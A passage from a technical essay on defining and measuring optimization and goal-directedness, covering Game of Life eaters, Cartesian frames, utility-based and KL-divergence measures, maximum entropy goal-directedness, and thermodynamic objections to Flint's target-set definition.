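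Even fixing allows something to destroy the block and rebuild it later. Collman's chess guard has to keep the pieces in place throughout, so the property must hold at every tick. Conway posed a question of this kind in 1972, when he asked whether there is a bounded pattern whose central cell never changes, whatever is on the rest of the board. LifeWiki's *Problem* lists the question as open.

### Disturbances that are already on the board

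In Flint's definition, something outside the system may change its state during a run. Krakovna and Kumar instead include the disturbance in the starting board. To delay the disturbance by 100 ticks, one can place the glider 25 cells further back. The grid is the whole world, so a glider hitting the eater is an ordinary event in the run. Krakovna and Kumar note that a definition allowing changes from outside is also possible and might be informative.

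The two kinds of disturbance can have very different effects. When the glider arrives, the eater loses its corner cell and then regains it. If someone deletes the same cell from an isolated eater, the cell has only two live neighbours, so it stays dead, and the whole pattern vanishes after six ticks. No context can test this damage directly, because the mask guarantees that every run starts with an intact eater. Testing it would require treating the damaged eater as a new pattern p.

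Some disturbances cannot happen within a run. For example, a "Garden of Eden" is a pattern that no earlier board can produce. According to LifeWiki, a 1962 theorem by Edward Moore guarantees that Life has such patterns. Somebody outside the grid could draw one at tick 100, but no starting arrangement of gliders could produce it. Robustness within a set of contexts is therefore weaker than recovery from every outside change.

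### Stray cells

A dead cell needs three live neighbours to become live, so one or two stray live cells far from anything else die at the next tick. Krakovna and Kumar gave the empty board as an example of an optimizing system because it recovers when such cells are added. They withdrew the example after realizing that the same argument would apply to every finite pattern. For instance, a stray cell in an empty part of the grid does not affect a block, a glider or an eater.

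One commenter accepted this consequence. If two planets 20 light years away are about to collide, the universe as a whole will reach a state in which they have collided, whatever people on Earth do. The commenter proposed analysing causally separate parts as separate optimizing systems. This would explain why the stray cell seems irrelevant to the eater, but the empty area around the cell would still count as its own optimizing system.

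Replacing the eater with dead cells is a more direct test. The stray cell still dies, but a glider that the eater would have destroyed keeps going, so the eater contributes to the glider's destruction and not to the stray cell's death. This test relies on the comparison Filan criticized, between outcomes with and without a system, and it could still give the wrong result if a second eater behind the first would destroy the glider anyway.

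The choice of contexts can even change whether a pattern counts as an optimizing system. Krakovna and Kumar say that a block is not one, but Life Lexicon calls it the first known eater, because it can destroy beehives that another pattern, the queen bee, produces. So a block is like a bottle cap in one set of contexts and like a ball in a valley in another. Robustness depends on p, P and C together, so it makes little sense to ask whether a block optimizes without specifying P and C.

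Krakovna and Kumar wanted to call a system a stronger optimizer if it reaches a smaller target from a larger set of contexts, but they did not settle on a way to measure either size. Building a highly robust pattern is also difficult. LifeWiki still lists it as an open problem whether any bounded pattern can absorb a single glider from every direction and position without lasting effects. The seven-cell eater is robust only within a narrow set of contexts, even if that set includes infinitely many starting distances.

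### Strategies that work in every environment

Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing an agent's options, include a condition much like robustness. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set A of options for the agent, a set E of environments, and a function that combines an option a with an environment e to give a possible world a·e. A finite frame is a table with one row for each option and one column for each environment.

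In slides with the same title, Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, calls a set S of worlds *ensurable* if

there is an a in A such that a·e is in S for every e in E.

In one example, an agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella before knowing whether it will rain. The agent can ensure that it has an umbrella, but not that it has one if and only if it rains. If it can see the weather first, the table gains a row for the policy "carry an umbrella if and only if it rains", and the agent can ensure that outcome too. A strategy in this sense can therefore be a fixed choice or a rule for reacting to events.

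Garrabrant then adds an environment in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The agent can no longer ensure that it has an umbrella, only that it has one or the meteor strikes. In an exchange with Flint about combining Cartesian frames with his definition, a commenter suggested a version that avoids this problem. It requires the strategy to succeed only in some large set B of environments:

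a·e is in S for every e in B.

If B contains rain and sun but no meteor, the agent can again ensure that it has an umbrella. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* points out that removing environments never makes an ensurable set unensurable. The commenter also required that the agent actually adopt the strategy, since a frame describes only what an agent could do. B would replace Flint's basin and perturbations, but the commenter noticed that it covers only the environment, whereas Flint also allows changes to the agent. The mask in Life also covers only the environment.

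Krakovna and Kumar's condition fits this form if p is the option, C is the set of environments, and each world is an entire run of the board. S then contains complete histories instead of states, so there is no requirement for the starting state to belong to it. To compare the eater with an alternative, let S be all the runs in which, from some tick onward, every cell outside the 28 masked ones is dead:

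| In the 28 masked cells | Glider on the eater's diagonal | No other live cells | Glider moving away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eater | in S | in S | not in S |
| Dead cells only | not in S | in S | not in S |

The eater secures S in the first two environments, but in the second, dead cells secure it just as well. This difference has a name in Cartesian frames, where a set is *preventable* if some option keeps the world out of it in every environment, and *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable.

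If the only environments are the ten gliders, S is controllable, because the eater ensures it and the dead cells prevent it. Adding the empty context makes S uncontrollable. The eater still ensures S, but neither option prevents it, because the empty context is already in the target and the choice between the two patterns makes no difference there. This result depends on which options are in the table. A third option, a pattern that sends out gliders of its own, might prevent S even in the empty context.

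## A traveller who always wants to go faster: no target set

The eater's target is a set of boards, and the missile's is the set of states in which it has hit the aircraft. In a comment on *The ground of optimization*, Richard Ngo objected that some goals have no target set, such as the goal of travelling as fast as possible.

A traveller who switches from walking to cycling, and then to a train at 300 km/h, does better each time without reaching a final state. If the target were "at least 300 km/h", the traveller would have no reason to look for a plane. There is no physical end point either, because nothing with mass can reach the speed of light, so for every speed the traveller can reach there is a faster one. Flint had met the same difficulty in his own essay, where he took the target for a person trying to make money to be a high bank balance and remarked that it has no upper bound.

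### An ordering instead of a target

An ordering of states from worse to better can replace the target set, as can a utility function, which also measures how much better one state is than another. A target set is an ordering with only two ranks, success and failure. An ordering works like a series of target sets, each inside the one before, such as speeds of at least 5 km/h, at least 20 km/h and at least 300 km/h. The traveller optimizes by entering these sets one after another, and the series need not end.

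Joe Collman suggested a utility function for the chess guard. Vanessa Kosoy also preferred one in a review of Flint's essay, because states usually range from better to worse for an agent rather than dividing into good and bad. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Alex Altair uses only an ordering of states. The observer supplies this ordering, and nobody inside the system has to prefer states in that order.

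Flint replied to Ngo that any behaviour fits some ordering. This is nearly true even of whole systems. If a system follows a fixed rule and never returns to an earlier state, an observer can rank every state below the one that follows it, so that the system improves at every step, wherever it starts. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) gives the example of two gases mixing in a container, which are optimizing if more mixed states rank higher.

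A commenter, ESRogs, answered that target sets chosen after the fact have the same fault, since an observer can call whatever state a system ends in its target. That is true for a single run, but Flint's definition offers some protection because the system has to move toward the same target from many starting states. A target invented to fit one break of the billiard balls fails at the next break. A target that includes every possible result may be too large to qualify, but an ordering can't be ruled out this way because it has no size.

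Altair conceded in a comment that one can turn any trajectory into an ordering, but considered the problem solved. *Draft: Inferring minimizers* gives the proposed solution, which uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. "Faster is better" takes a very short program, while a ranking that copies a traveller's route stop by stop takes a program about as long as the route. Requiring a short program resembles Yudkowsky's rule that a supposed goal must shorten the description of what happens. This requirement excludes orderings made up to fit one history, but it doesn't exclude the gases, because "more mixed is better" also takes a short program.

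A rock alone in an empty universe is an extreme case. Nothing ever happens to it, yet it perfectly maximizes a utility function that gives every state the same value. A yes-or-no definition of optimization needs a special exception for such functions, but a measure can give the rock a score of zero. Yudkowsky's measure does so because all outcomes tie.

### What an ordering leaves out

An ordering is not enough to compare agents whose results depend on chance. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* describes one agent that reaches the best state or the third-best, each with probability 0.5, and another that reaches the second-best with probability 0.99 and the fourth-best with probability 0.01. The values below are invented, but both rows rank the four states in the same order:

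| Values of the four states, best first | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1, 0 | 5.5 | 8.91 |
| 10, 2, 1, 0 | 5.5 | 1.98 |

Time causes a similar problem. If one traveller is fast in the morning and another in the evening, an ordering of speeds does not determine which trip was better. Somebody has to choose what to compare, such as their final, lowest or median speeds.

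Altair accepts the first limitation and uses it to distinguish optimization from agency. Agents need utilities to choose between uncertain outcomes, whereas gradient descent only needs the direction in which the function decreases.

Yudkowsky's measure turns an ordering into numbers that can be averaged, but the average can favour the worse action. *Optimisation Measures*, the August 2023 follow-up to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, gives an example with three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, each with a default probability of 1/3. One action always yields 3. Another yields 0 or 4 with equal probability, for an average of 2. The first action scores log₂(3/2), about 0.58 bits, and the second averages half of log₂(3), about 0.79. The second scores higher because the measure doesn't reflect how close 3 is to 4.

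### Three attempts to use utilities

The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Multiplying every utility by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change an agent's choices. It should therefore not change a measure of optimization either, which is a problem for two of the three proposals that the 2023 posts review.

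John Wentworth turns a utility function into a probability distribution by making each outcome's probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to minimizing the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code designed for that distribution. But each bit saved is one unit of utility gained, so raising the chance of success from 1/2 to 3/4 saves 0.25 bits if success is worth 1 and 2 bits if it is worth 8.

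In 2012, Altair tentatively suggested dividing the rate at which expected utility grows by its current value. The equivalent for a single action is to divide the increase in expected utility by its default value. Raising expected utility from 0.5 to 0.75 scores 0.5, but if every utility is 10 higher, the increase is from 10.5 to 10.75 and the score is only 0.024.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to avoid both problems by measuring each outcome's utility relative to the worst one. It then takes the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one, and converts this share into bits as Yudkowsky does. With the outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, the best one accounts for 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. The score no longer depends on the units of utility, but it now depends on impossible outcomes, since adding one worth −1,000 raises it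 to about 1.58 bits. By the post's own formula, the score approaches Yudkowsky's original one as the added outcome gets worse, although the post claims that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low.

The post's proposal also fails at its purpose, which was to give the second-best of three outcomes a higher score when it is almost as good as the best. The formula always gives the second-best outcome a score of zero, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total.

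### Garrabrant's smallest change

Scott Garrabrant proposed to measure how much one would have to disturb the default distribution to do as well as the action did. The measure of disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes, it is

D(p‖q) = the sum over all outcomes x of p(x) × log₂(p(x)/q(x)).

It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. If outcomes follow p, it is the average number of bits of evidence each outcome provides for p over q.

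Let p be the default distribution, a the distribution that results from the action, and u the utility function. If the action does better than the default, Garrabrant's score is

the smallest D(p‖q) among all q whose expected utility is at least that of a.

Suppose an action raises the chance of success from 1/2 to 3/4. With only two outcomes, the nearest distribution that does at least as well is a itself, so the score is

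½ × log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ × log₂(0.5/0.25) = −0.29 + 0.50 ≈ 0.21 bits.

The order of p and q matters, since D(q‖p) would be about 0.19 bits, and it matters most at the extremes. An action that makes success certain scores infinitely many bits, because no finite amount of this kind of disturbance removes a possibility that the default includes. Making an outcome possible that the default excludes does not by itself make the score infinite. If nobody would otherwise have fired, a missile that hits nine times in ten has an infinite score by Yudkowsky's measure but scores log₂(1/0.1), about 3.3 bits, by Garrabrant's.

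The score doesn't count changes that fail to improve the outcome. Suppose success pays the same prize in either a red or a blue envelope, with each colour equally likely by default. An action raises the chance of success to 3/4 and also makes red five times as likely as blue. The divergence from the default is 0.42 bits, but the action still scores 0.21 because keeping the colours equally likely would have been just as good.

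If the action does worse than the default, the score is negative. Its size is the smallest D(a‖q) among all q at least as good as the default, which is the disturbance needed to undo the damage.

### Seven requirements

*Optimisation Measures* lists seven requirements for a measure of an action's optimization, given p, a and u:

1. The score changes continuously with p, a and u.
2. Multiplying u by a positive number does not change the score.
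3. Adding a constant to u does not change it.
4. The score is zero if a has the same expected utility as p.
5. Of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility has the higher score.
6. If someone chooses between two actions at random, the score of the mixture is the average of their scores, weighted by the probabilities.
7. The measure is "interesting and not weird".

The main result is that a measure meets the first six requirements if and only if it has the form

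score = k × (expected utility under a − expected utility under p),

where k is positive and may depend on p and u, but not on a. It must vary continuously and cancel out the units of u.

The proof is short. The sixth requirement gives every outcome its own score and makes an action's score the average of these. The fifth ensures that the averages rank actions exactly as expected utility does. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the outcomes' scores are their utilities, apart from the unit and zero point. The fourth requirement fixes the zero point, so only the unit, set by k, remains free.

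This conflicts with the seventh requirement, because a rescaled expected utility adds nothing new. In the two-outcome case, for example, raising the chance of success from 1/2 to 3/4 must score half as much as raising it to 1. But the seventh requirement is informal, so this does not strictly prove impossibility. The post calls the result "moderately strong evidence", since a clever choice of k might still be interesting.

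The constant utility function causes a stricter conflict, which the post overlooks. If we keep dividing any utility function by 10, the utilities approach zero everywhere, but the second requirement keeps the score the same. When the utilities are all zero, every action has the same expected utility, so the fourth requirement sets the score to zero. Continuity then forces the original score to be zero for every action, which violates the fifth requirement. We can avoid this by excluding constant functions or accepting that the score jumps there. Excluding them makes the first six requirements compatible, for example with k equal to 1 divided by the difference between the highest and lowest utility.

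Garrabrant's proposal gives up the sixth requirement. Someone who tosses a coin to decide between the default and the action that succeeds 3/4 of the time has a 5/8 chance of success. The coin toss scores 0.047 bits, less than half the average of the two options' scores, 0 and 0.21. Individual outcomes therefore have no scores.

According to the post, the proposal meets the first five requirements, but the fifth fails for actions that do worse than the default. Suppose three outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely by default, for an average of 1. One action yields 0 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 1, so it averages 0.9 and scores −0.10 bits. Another yields 0 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 2. Its average is lower, at 0.8, but its score is higher, at about −0.03, because moving a little probability from 0 to 2 is enough to bring the average back to 1.

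The post suggests weakening the sixth requirement to convexity, so that a mixture may score less than the average but not more. It also suggests studying sequences of actions, because Claude Shannon's measure of information adds up over independent events and a measure of optimization perhaps should too. More radically, utility functions may already be the right measure, or optimization may have nothing to do with them, as Altair thinks. The search for a measure might also need a practical use to guide it instead of an analogy with information theory.

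A commenter questioned the fourth and fifth requirements, arguing that robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it may earn less than a menial job but doesn't obviously take less optimization. The reply was that one might want to credit only useful optimization. Difficulty and usefulness are different quantities, and a measure that meets the first six requirements can capture only usefulness.

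### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how much a supposed goal helps predict what a system does. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness. Like Flint's definition, and unlike one based on internal search, it depends on behaviour.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The calculation has three steps:

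1. For each level of success that the mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This covers clumsy mice as well as perfect ones, with as few other assumptions as possible.
2. Choose the level at which this model best predicts the real mouse, here 80%.
3. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely.

Accuracy here is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the mouse's actual choice. The result is 0.28 bits (0.19 in the natural logarithms that MacDermott and colleagues use). A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the utility function predicts its behaviour equally well when reversed, but one can give it a negative score instead.

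For a single choice between success and failure, this is the KL divergence in the opposite direction from Garrabrant's. If success has a default chance of 1/2, the three measures compare as follows, in bits:

| Chance of success | Yudkowsky's measure, averaged | Garrabrant's measure | Maximum entropy goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 99/100 | 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.92 |
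| 1 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

Suppose each of five stations has four trains with different speeds, assigned to the platforms at random. A traveller who always takes the fastest train scores 2 bits per station, or 10 in total, without having a target speed. A traveller who instead always takes the train on platform 3 scores zero for any utility function that depends only on speed.

This also limits Flint's problem of goals that fit any behaviour. If the utility function could depend on the platform, the second traveller would also score 10 bits, for the goal of using platform 3. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so they measure goals over other variables, such as the states that the actions lead to. The observer still has to choose those variables. The measure is zero for a constant utility function and for anything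 the system cannot affect, so the rock scores zero.

Their experiments used a small grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal square without the wind blowing it off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal region from one square to four, the best policy's score for that goal fell, because success had become weaker evidence of deliberate optimization. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than its actual goal did.

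Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss this kind of ambiguity in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and these goals are hard to separate without defining each precisely. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and that goal-directedness cannot be an objective quantity.

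Some of their other examples are less damaging. In a maze without cheese, or one where every path leads into the same black hole, all behaviour is equally optimal, and they object that random behaviour then looks the same as the pursuit of a goal. But the measure rightly gives zero if the outcome is the same whatever the mouse does.

A stone that "craves" cheese but cannot move raises the question of ability. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method by Tom Everitt and others that tests what a system can do, then compares its behaviour with the best it could achieve with those abilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that, in language models, goal-directedness in this sense is measurably distinct from performance. It also cites a 2025 proof that behaviour reveals less about a system's goals when its model of the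 world is wrong. For example, a traveller with an outdated timetable may take the slowest train while trying to take the fastest.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses a ratio instead. It generates policies in two ways, one more goal-directed than the other, and divides the probability of the observed policy under the first by its probability under the second. A ratio of 8 means the more goal-directed method is eight times as likely to produce that policy. The result therefore depends on the choice of methods, much as Yudkowsky's score depends on the baseline.

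## A mushroom in a sealed chamber: a target larger than the start

Unlike the traveller who always wants to go faster, a mushroom growing in a sealed chamber has a target set. But if we count every arrangement of atoms, there are more grown states than states from which the mushroom can start growing. In a comment under *The ground of optimization*, clwainwright concluded that no closed physical system satisfies Flint's definition, because the definition requires the target set to be smaller than the basin of attraction.

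One of Flint's examples is a tree in a sealed region 100 metres on each side. The comment objects that soil, a tree and waste heat have vastly more possible configurations than soil, a seed and sunlight. Because a tree takes in light and loses heat, it might not count as a closed system, so the comment also considers a chamber that contains only soil, air and fungal spores. A fungus needs no light, because it gets its energy by breaking down dead plant matter, and it gives off carbon dioxide, water and heat. If a growing tree optimizes, a growing mushroom should too.

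But the chamber's entropy has risen. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of exact arrangements that fit a description. Far more arrangements fit "soil, air and a grown mushroom" than "soil, air and spores", largely because the extra heat can be spread among the atoms in so many ways. The same is true when Flint's builders put up the house in a sealed chamber, because they turn their food into heat as they work.

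### Why a reversible system cannot shrink

The objection doesn't depend on any details of how mushrooms grow. Leaving quantum measurement aside, the known laws of physics are reversible, which means that two different exact states never turn into the same one. Let F be the rule that takes each state to the next, S the starting set and T the target. Then

if F is reversible and every state in S is in T after t ticks, T has at least as many states as S.

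The proof is by counting. If S has eight states, they lead to eight different states after t ticks, and a target with only seven states cannot contain all eight.

If a reversible system has finitely many states and must stay in the target once it gets there, the basin cannot be larger than the target either. Every state of such a system lies on a loop, so the system always returns to the state it started in. If it stays in the target forever after arriving, its whole loop must lie inside the target, so it started there. If the system only has to reach the target, the basin can be larger. For example, on a loop of eight states with one target state, the system reaches the target from any state within seven ticks, but leaves at the next tick.

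The ball in the ten-position valley avoids this result only because its rule isn't reversible. A ball at position 3, 4 or 5 will next be at position 4, so you can't tell from its position where it came from. A real ball warms the ground and the air as it slows down, and the exact motions of their atoms still depend on where it started.

Positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many exact states and counting them no longer works. We can instead measure the volume of a set of states in phase space, which has six dimensions for each particle, three for position and three for momentum, or 12 for two particles. By Liouville's theorem, a set of states may change shape as a closed system evolves, but its volume stays the same. *Jaynes on Entropy* concludes that a machine can reliably turn states of one description into states of another only if the second description covers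 at least as much volume as the first.

Suppose a particle moves freely along a line. It starts somewhere between 0 and 1 metre, with a velocity between 0 and 1 metre per second. On a graph of position against velocity, these states form a square with an area of 1. A second later, the position may be anywhere from 0 to 2 metres, and the square has become a slanted parallelogram, still with an area of 1. If we then reverse every velocity, the range of positions shrinks from 2 metres back to 1 over the next second. Someone who recorded only positions would see the possibilities converge, although the area on the graph stayed the same.

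Entropy can still increase while the volume stays the same. A compact set can stretch into long, thin strands, and any simple description that includes all of them also includes much of the space in between. The states that develop from the spores are no more numerous than the starting states, but the description "a grown mushroom" also includes all the other arrangements that look the same.

### Moving the disorder elsewhere

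The smallest model of a way out has two bits, one for the system and one for its environment. The system may start as 0 or 1, but the environment starts blank, at 0. If we write the system's bit first, the joint starting set is {00, 10}. The two bits then swap values:

00 → 00
10 → 01

The joint set is now {00, 01}. It still has two states, as reversibility requires, but the system is 0 in both. The system's range has shrunk from two values to one because the environment now holds the system's old value.

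The environment must start blank. If it, like the system, could start as 0 or 1, all four joint states would be possible both before and after the swap, and so would both values of the system. Swapping twice doesn't help, because the second swap returns the old value to the system.

Daniel C, in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, divides the ways of narrowing a subsystem according to what happens to its disorder. An agent can release it into the environment as heat or store it in its own memory. The swap is a model of either, depending on what the second bit represents. The agent can also use information it already has about the subsystem. In the two-bit model, the second bit then starts as a copy of the system's, and the rule is to flip the system if the second bit is 1:

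| Second bit at the start | Rule | Joint states before | Joint states after | Possible values of the system | Possible values of the second bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | swap the two bits | 00, 10 | 00, 01 | from 2 to 1 | from 1 to 2 |
| Copy of the system | flip the system if the second bit is 1 | 00, 11 | 00, 01 | from 2 to 1 | 2 throughout |

With a copy, the second bit becomes no more uncertain than it was. But making the copy takes a blank bit, so the agent has already used up the same resource. Daniel C describes Maxwell's demon in these terms. The demon is an imaginary creature that guards a door between two halves of a box of gas and lets molecules pass only from left to right, until they are all on the right. Each molecule may have started on either side, and if physics is reversible, something must still record which. That record is in the demon's memory, so the demon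 can continue only while it has blank memory left.

Once the memory is full, the demon has to erase it. *Is The Szilard Cycle Reversible?* (2022) describes Landauer's principle as a conjecture that erasing stored data takes a minimum amount of energy per bit. The counting argument shows why one would expect this. Resetting a bit turns two possible values into one, so the number of possible states of its surroundings must at least double. If heat absorbed at room temperature causes the doubling, it takes about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The one-step solver, which overwrote a register with 32 possible values, erased up to five bits and so had to release up to about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, though real computers release far more.

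The mushroom is like the system's bit in the swap. Its own parts end up in a narrow range of arrangements, while the rest of the chamber becomes more disordered. The target can be much smaller than the starting set if the description covers only the mushroom's shape, but it is larger if the description covers every atom in the chamber. Flint can keep his requirement that the system be physically closed, but the target must be defined by only some of the variables inside it.

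### Outside power and a time limit

Flint considered adding a time limit and allowing the system a power source outside its boundary. Each refinement solves a real problem, but neither is enough to make the target smaller than the starting set.

Four bits in a ring can represent a system with a limited supply of order. One bit is the system, which may start as 0 or 1, and the other three start blank. At each tick, every bit passes its value to the next one round the ring. If the system starts as 1, the ring goes through these states, with the system's bit first:

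1000 → 0001 → 0010 → 0100 → 1000

The system is 0 for three ticks, and then its original value returns. It also recovers from a perturbation: if someone changes it to 1 after the first tick, the next blank bit makes it 0 again at the second, although the added 1 comes back three ticks later. With 1,000 blank bits, the system would be 0 for 1,000 ticks. A time limit therefore accounts for systems that work for a while and then run down. But however short the time limit, the target is four times as large as the joint starting set. The starting set has two states, while the target, "the system is 0", has eight, because the other three bits may have any values.

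An outside source could keep the system at 0 indefinitely by supplying a new blank bit at every tick and taking away the used one. Taking away the used bits is as important as supplying blank ones. If someone outside only pushes and pulls on the system, following a fixed schedule, each step is reversible and so is the whole series. Two different starting states therefore still lead to two different final states. Similarly, a refrigerator in a sealed, insulated room can draw electricity from outside and cool its food, but the room as a whole gets hotter. The Earth can stay cool despite absorbing sunlight because it radiates heat into space.

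If power may cross the boundary, the definition also has to specify what else may cross it. A cable that carries electricity could also carry instructions, and then someone outside might be steering the system. Flint required a closed system to rule this out.

### Size depends on the description

Leaving out the environment's bit made the target smaller than the starting set. Adding variables can have the same effect. In the comments under Flint's essay, Adam Gleave raised the problem of dummy variables that return to zero at every step, like the counter beside the capped bottle. Ten binary variables have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, so they make the basin 1,024 times as large without enlarging the target. If we measure optimization by

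log₂(size of the basin / size of the target),

every ten such variables add ten bits. They would raise the score of the ball in the ten-position valley from log₂(7), about 2.8 bits, to 12.8.

Gleave also mentioned a less artificial case, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. The program scores 8 bits by this formula if the variable takes up 8 bits of memory and 64 bits if it takes up 64, even though setting the larger variable is not eight times as difficult.

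Landauer's principle excludes some dummy variables but not all of them. If the variables exist only on paper, resetting them releases no heat, and a physicist can object that the range of possible physical states hasn't narrowed. But if they are real switches that may be in any position before the reset, the machine has to get rid of ten bits of disorder, so its score measures a physical change even if nobody cares about the switches.

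Gleave hoped for a measure on which observers with different models would agree to within a constant. Kolmogorov complexity has this property, because changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount. Daniel C uses it to define the entropy of an individual state without referring to anyone's beliefs. Suppose a demon has to record which side each of 1,000 molecules is on. In general this takes about 1,000 bits, but if the molecules alternate between left and right, a short program can reproduce the list, and the demon needs much less memory. The observer still has to divide the possible states into cells and assign a string to each. If the ten switches are in random positions, they still add about ten bits, because no short program describes them.

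When there are infinitely many states, the word "smaller" is ambiguous. DragonGod, in *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space*, points out that a square-root program can move from any positive number to a small interval around the root without reducing the number of possible states. For example, the formula 1.41 + x/1000 pairs each number x between 0 and 10 with a different number between 1.41 and 1.42, with none left over in either interval. The two intervals are equally large by this standard, although a program that moves every estimate from the longer one into the shorter one has clearly narrowed the range of estimates.

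One could instead compare the lengths of the two intervals. The longer is 1,000 times as long as the shorter, which gives a score of about 10 bits. But if the program stores x² instead of x, the same two sets run from 0 to 100 and from 1.9881 to 2.0164, so the ratio rises to about 3,500 and the score to 11.8 bits. If the program could start from any positive number, the score would be infinite, because the set of positive numbers has infinite length.

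DragonGod's solution is to compare probabilities, so that a move from a large set to a small one doesn't count as optimization if the small set was more probable anyway. A target can't be more probable than a basin that includes it, because a set is at least as probable as any part of it. But a target can be more probable than a starting set that lies outside it. If every arrangement of atoms in the chamber is equally probable, this is true of the mushroom, since the grown states outnumber the starting ones. The mushroom would then not be optimizing under DragonGod's rule. To count it as optimizing, one needs either a different probability distribution or a different comparison.

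### A metal bar and the universe

When one end of a metal bar is heated, the temperature evens out. A commenter asked Flint whether this makes the bar an optimizer, with uniform temperature as its target and every distribution of heat that doesn't vaporize the bar as its basin. If so, the second law of thermodynamics would make every closed system an optimizer of its entropy.

Flint's answer to similar examples, such as a decaying leaf and a hot rock in cool air, was that the target is nearly as large as the whole space, because most configurations have high entropy. Whether this is true depends on what one counts. Suppose the bar consists of atoms that are either hot or cold. Half the atoms are hot, each half of the bar has the same number of atoms, and heat moves when a hot atom and a cold one trade states. Call the bar "nearly even" if 40% to 60% of the hot atoms are on the left. One can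 count the possible numbers of hot atoms on the left, or the exact arrangements:

| Atoms in the bar | Nearly even splits | Score when counting splits | Share of arrangements that are nearly even | Score when counting arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 of 11 | 1.9 bits | 82% | 0.28 bits |
| 2,000 | 201 of 1,001 | 2.3 bits | more than 99.9999% | practically 0 |

Flint's answer fits the last column, and it also excludes the universe as a whole, which tends towards thinly spread particles at uniform temperature. The commenter replied that this is a single state by the other count, so the universe is an extremely powerful optimizer that takes almost forever to reach its target. The commenter thought that, counted by exact arrangements, the target is identical to the basin, not just almost as large. Any one ordered arrangement is no less likely than any one disordered arrangement, and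 the universe can reach an ordered one by chance. The argument about loops supports the commenter's view for a finite reversible system, because its basin is never larger than its target.

The commenter preferred to count large-scale states because they are what people care about. The mushroom would then qualify, but so would the bar and the universe. Counting exact arrangements excludes all three, but it also excludes the ball in the valley, one of Flint's main examples. As another commenter pointed out, a ball's energy can remain as motion in only a few ways, but it can spread as heat through the atoms of the ball and the ground in an enormous number of ways. Flint's answer about the leaf therefore applies to the ball too.

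Yudkowsky's measure can separate the mushroom from the bar, even when we count exact arrangements, because it compares the outcome with all the possibilities instead of with the starting set. Suppose the chamber's atoms have 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements with the same total energy, of which 2²⁰ contain spores and fresh soil and 2⁴⁰ contain a grown mushroom. These numbers are invented and far too small, but their order is realistic. The target is about a million times as large as the starting set, so Flint's comparison fails. But only one arrangement in 2⁶⁰ contains a mushroom, so if those arrangements rank highest, growing one scores 60 bits. The bar scores practically zero because nearly all its arrangements are nearly even. The universe also scores practically zero when it reaches its final state.

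This works only while the mushroom is alive. After the mushroom has used up its food and rotted, the chamber also approaches a state that most arrangements share. This also requires someone to rank mushrooms above everything else, and it gives the ball at the bottom of the valley a score near zero. Counting the ball as an optimizing system requires going back to a description that leaves out the heat.

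### Automata that cannot forget

The mushroom problem doesn't arise in the Game of Life, because Life's rules can turn different boards into the same one. For example, a board with a single live cell becomes empty, and an empty board stays empty. Alex Altair's 2022 post *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* recommends studying reversible automata, such as Critters, in which this cannot happen, because our universe also appears to be reversible.

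Because the rules are reversible, every pattern on a finite board must eventually return to its starting state. Altair argues from this that when two moving patterns collide, some live cells must eventually leave the area. If they all stayed, the area would be in effect a finite board on which the original patterns never reappeared.

Altair explained in the comments that a reversible world with finitely many states visits all the states it can reach equally often, so no long-term optimization is possible. A commenter objected that an optimizer might choose the initial state and so determine which states the world can reach. Suppose a world has two loops of four states each, with three good states on one loop and one on the other. Choosing the better loop raises the share of time spent in good states from 25% to 75%. But the choice has to come from outside the world or before its history begins,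 because anything inside the world is already on one of the loops. Something inside can still be useful for a long time, as the ring of four bits was for three ticks, but not forever.

The seven-cell eater could not work the same way under reversible rules. In Life, ten boards with gliders at different distances from the eater all end up as the same board, containing only the eater. A reversible automaton would have to keep the ten boards different at every later tick. An eater there might still recover its shape, but it would have to leave something behind, perhaps a departing glider whose position depended on how far the first glider had come.
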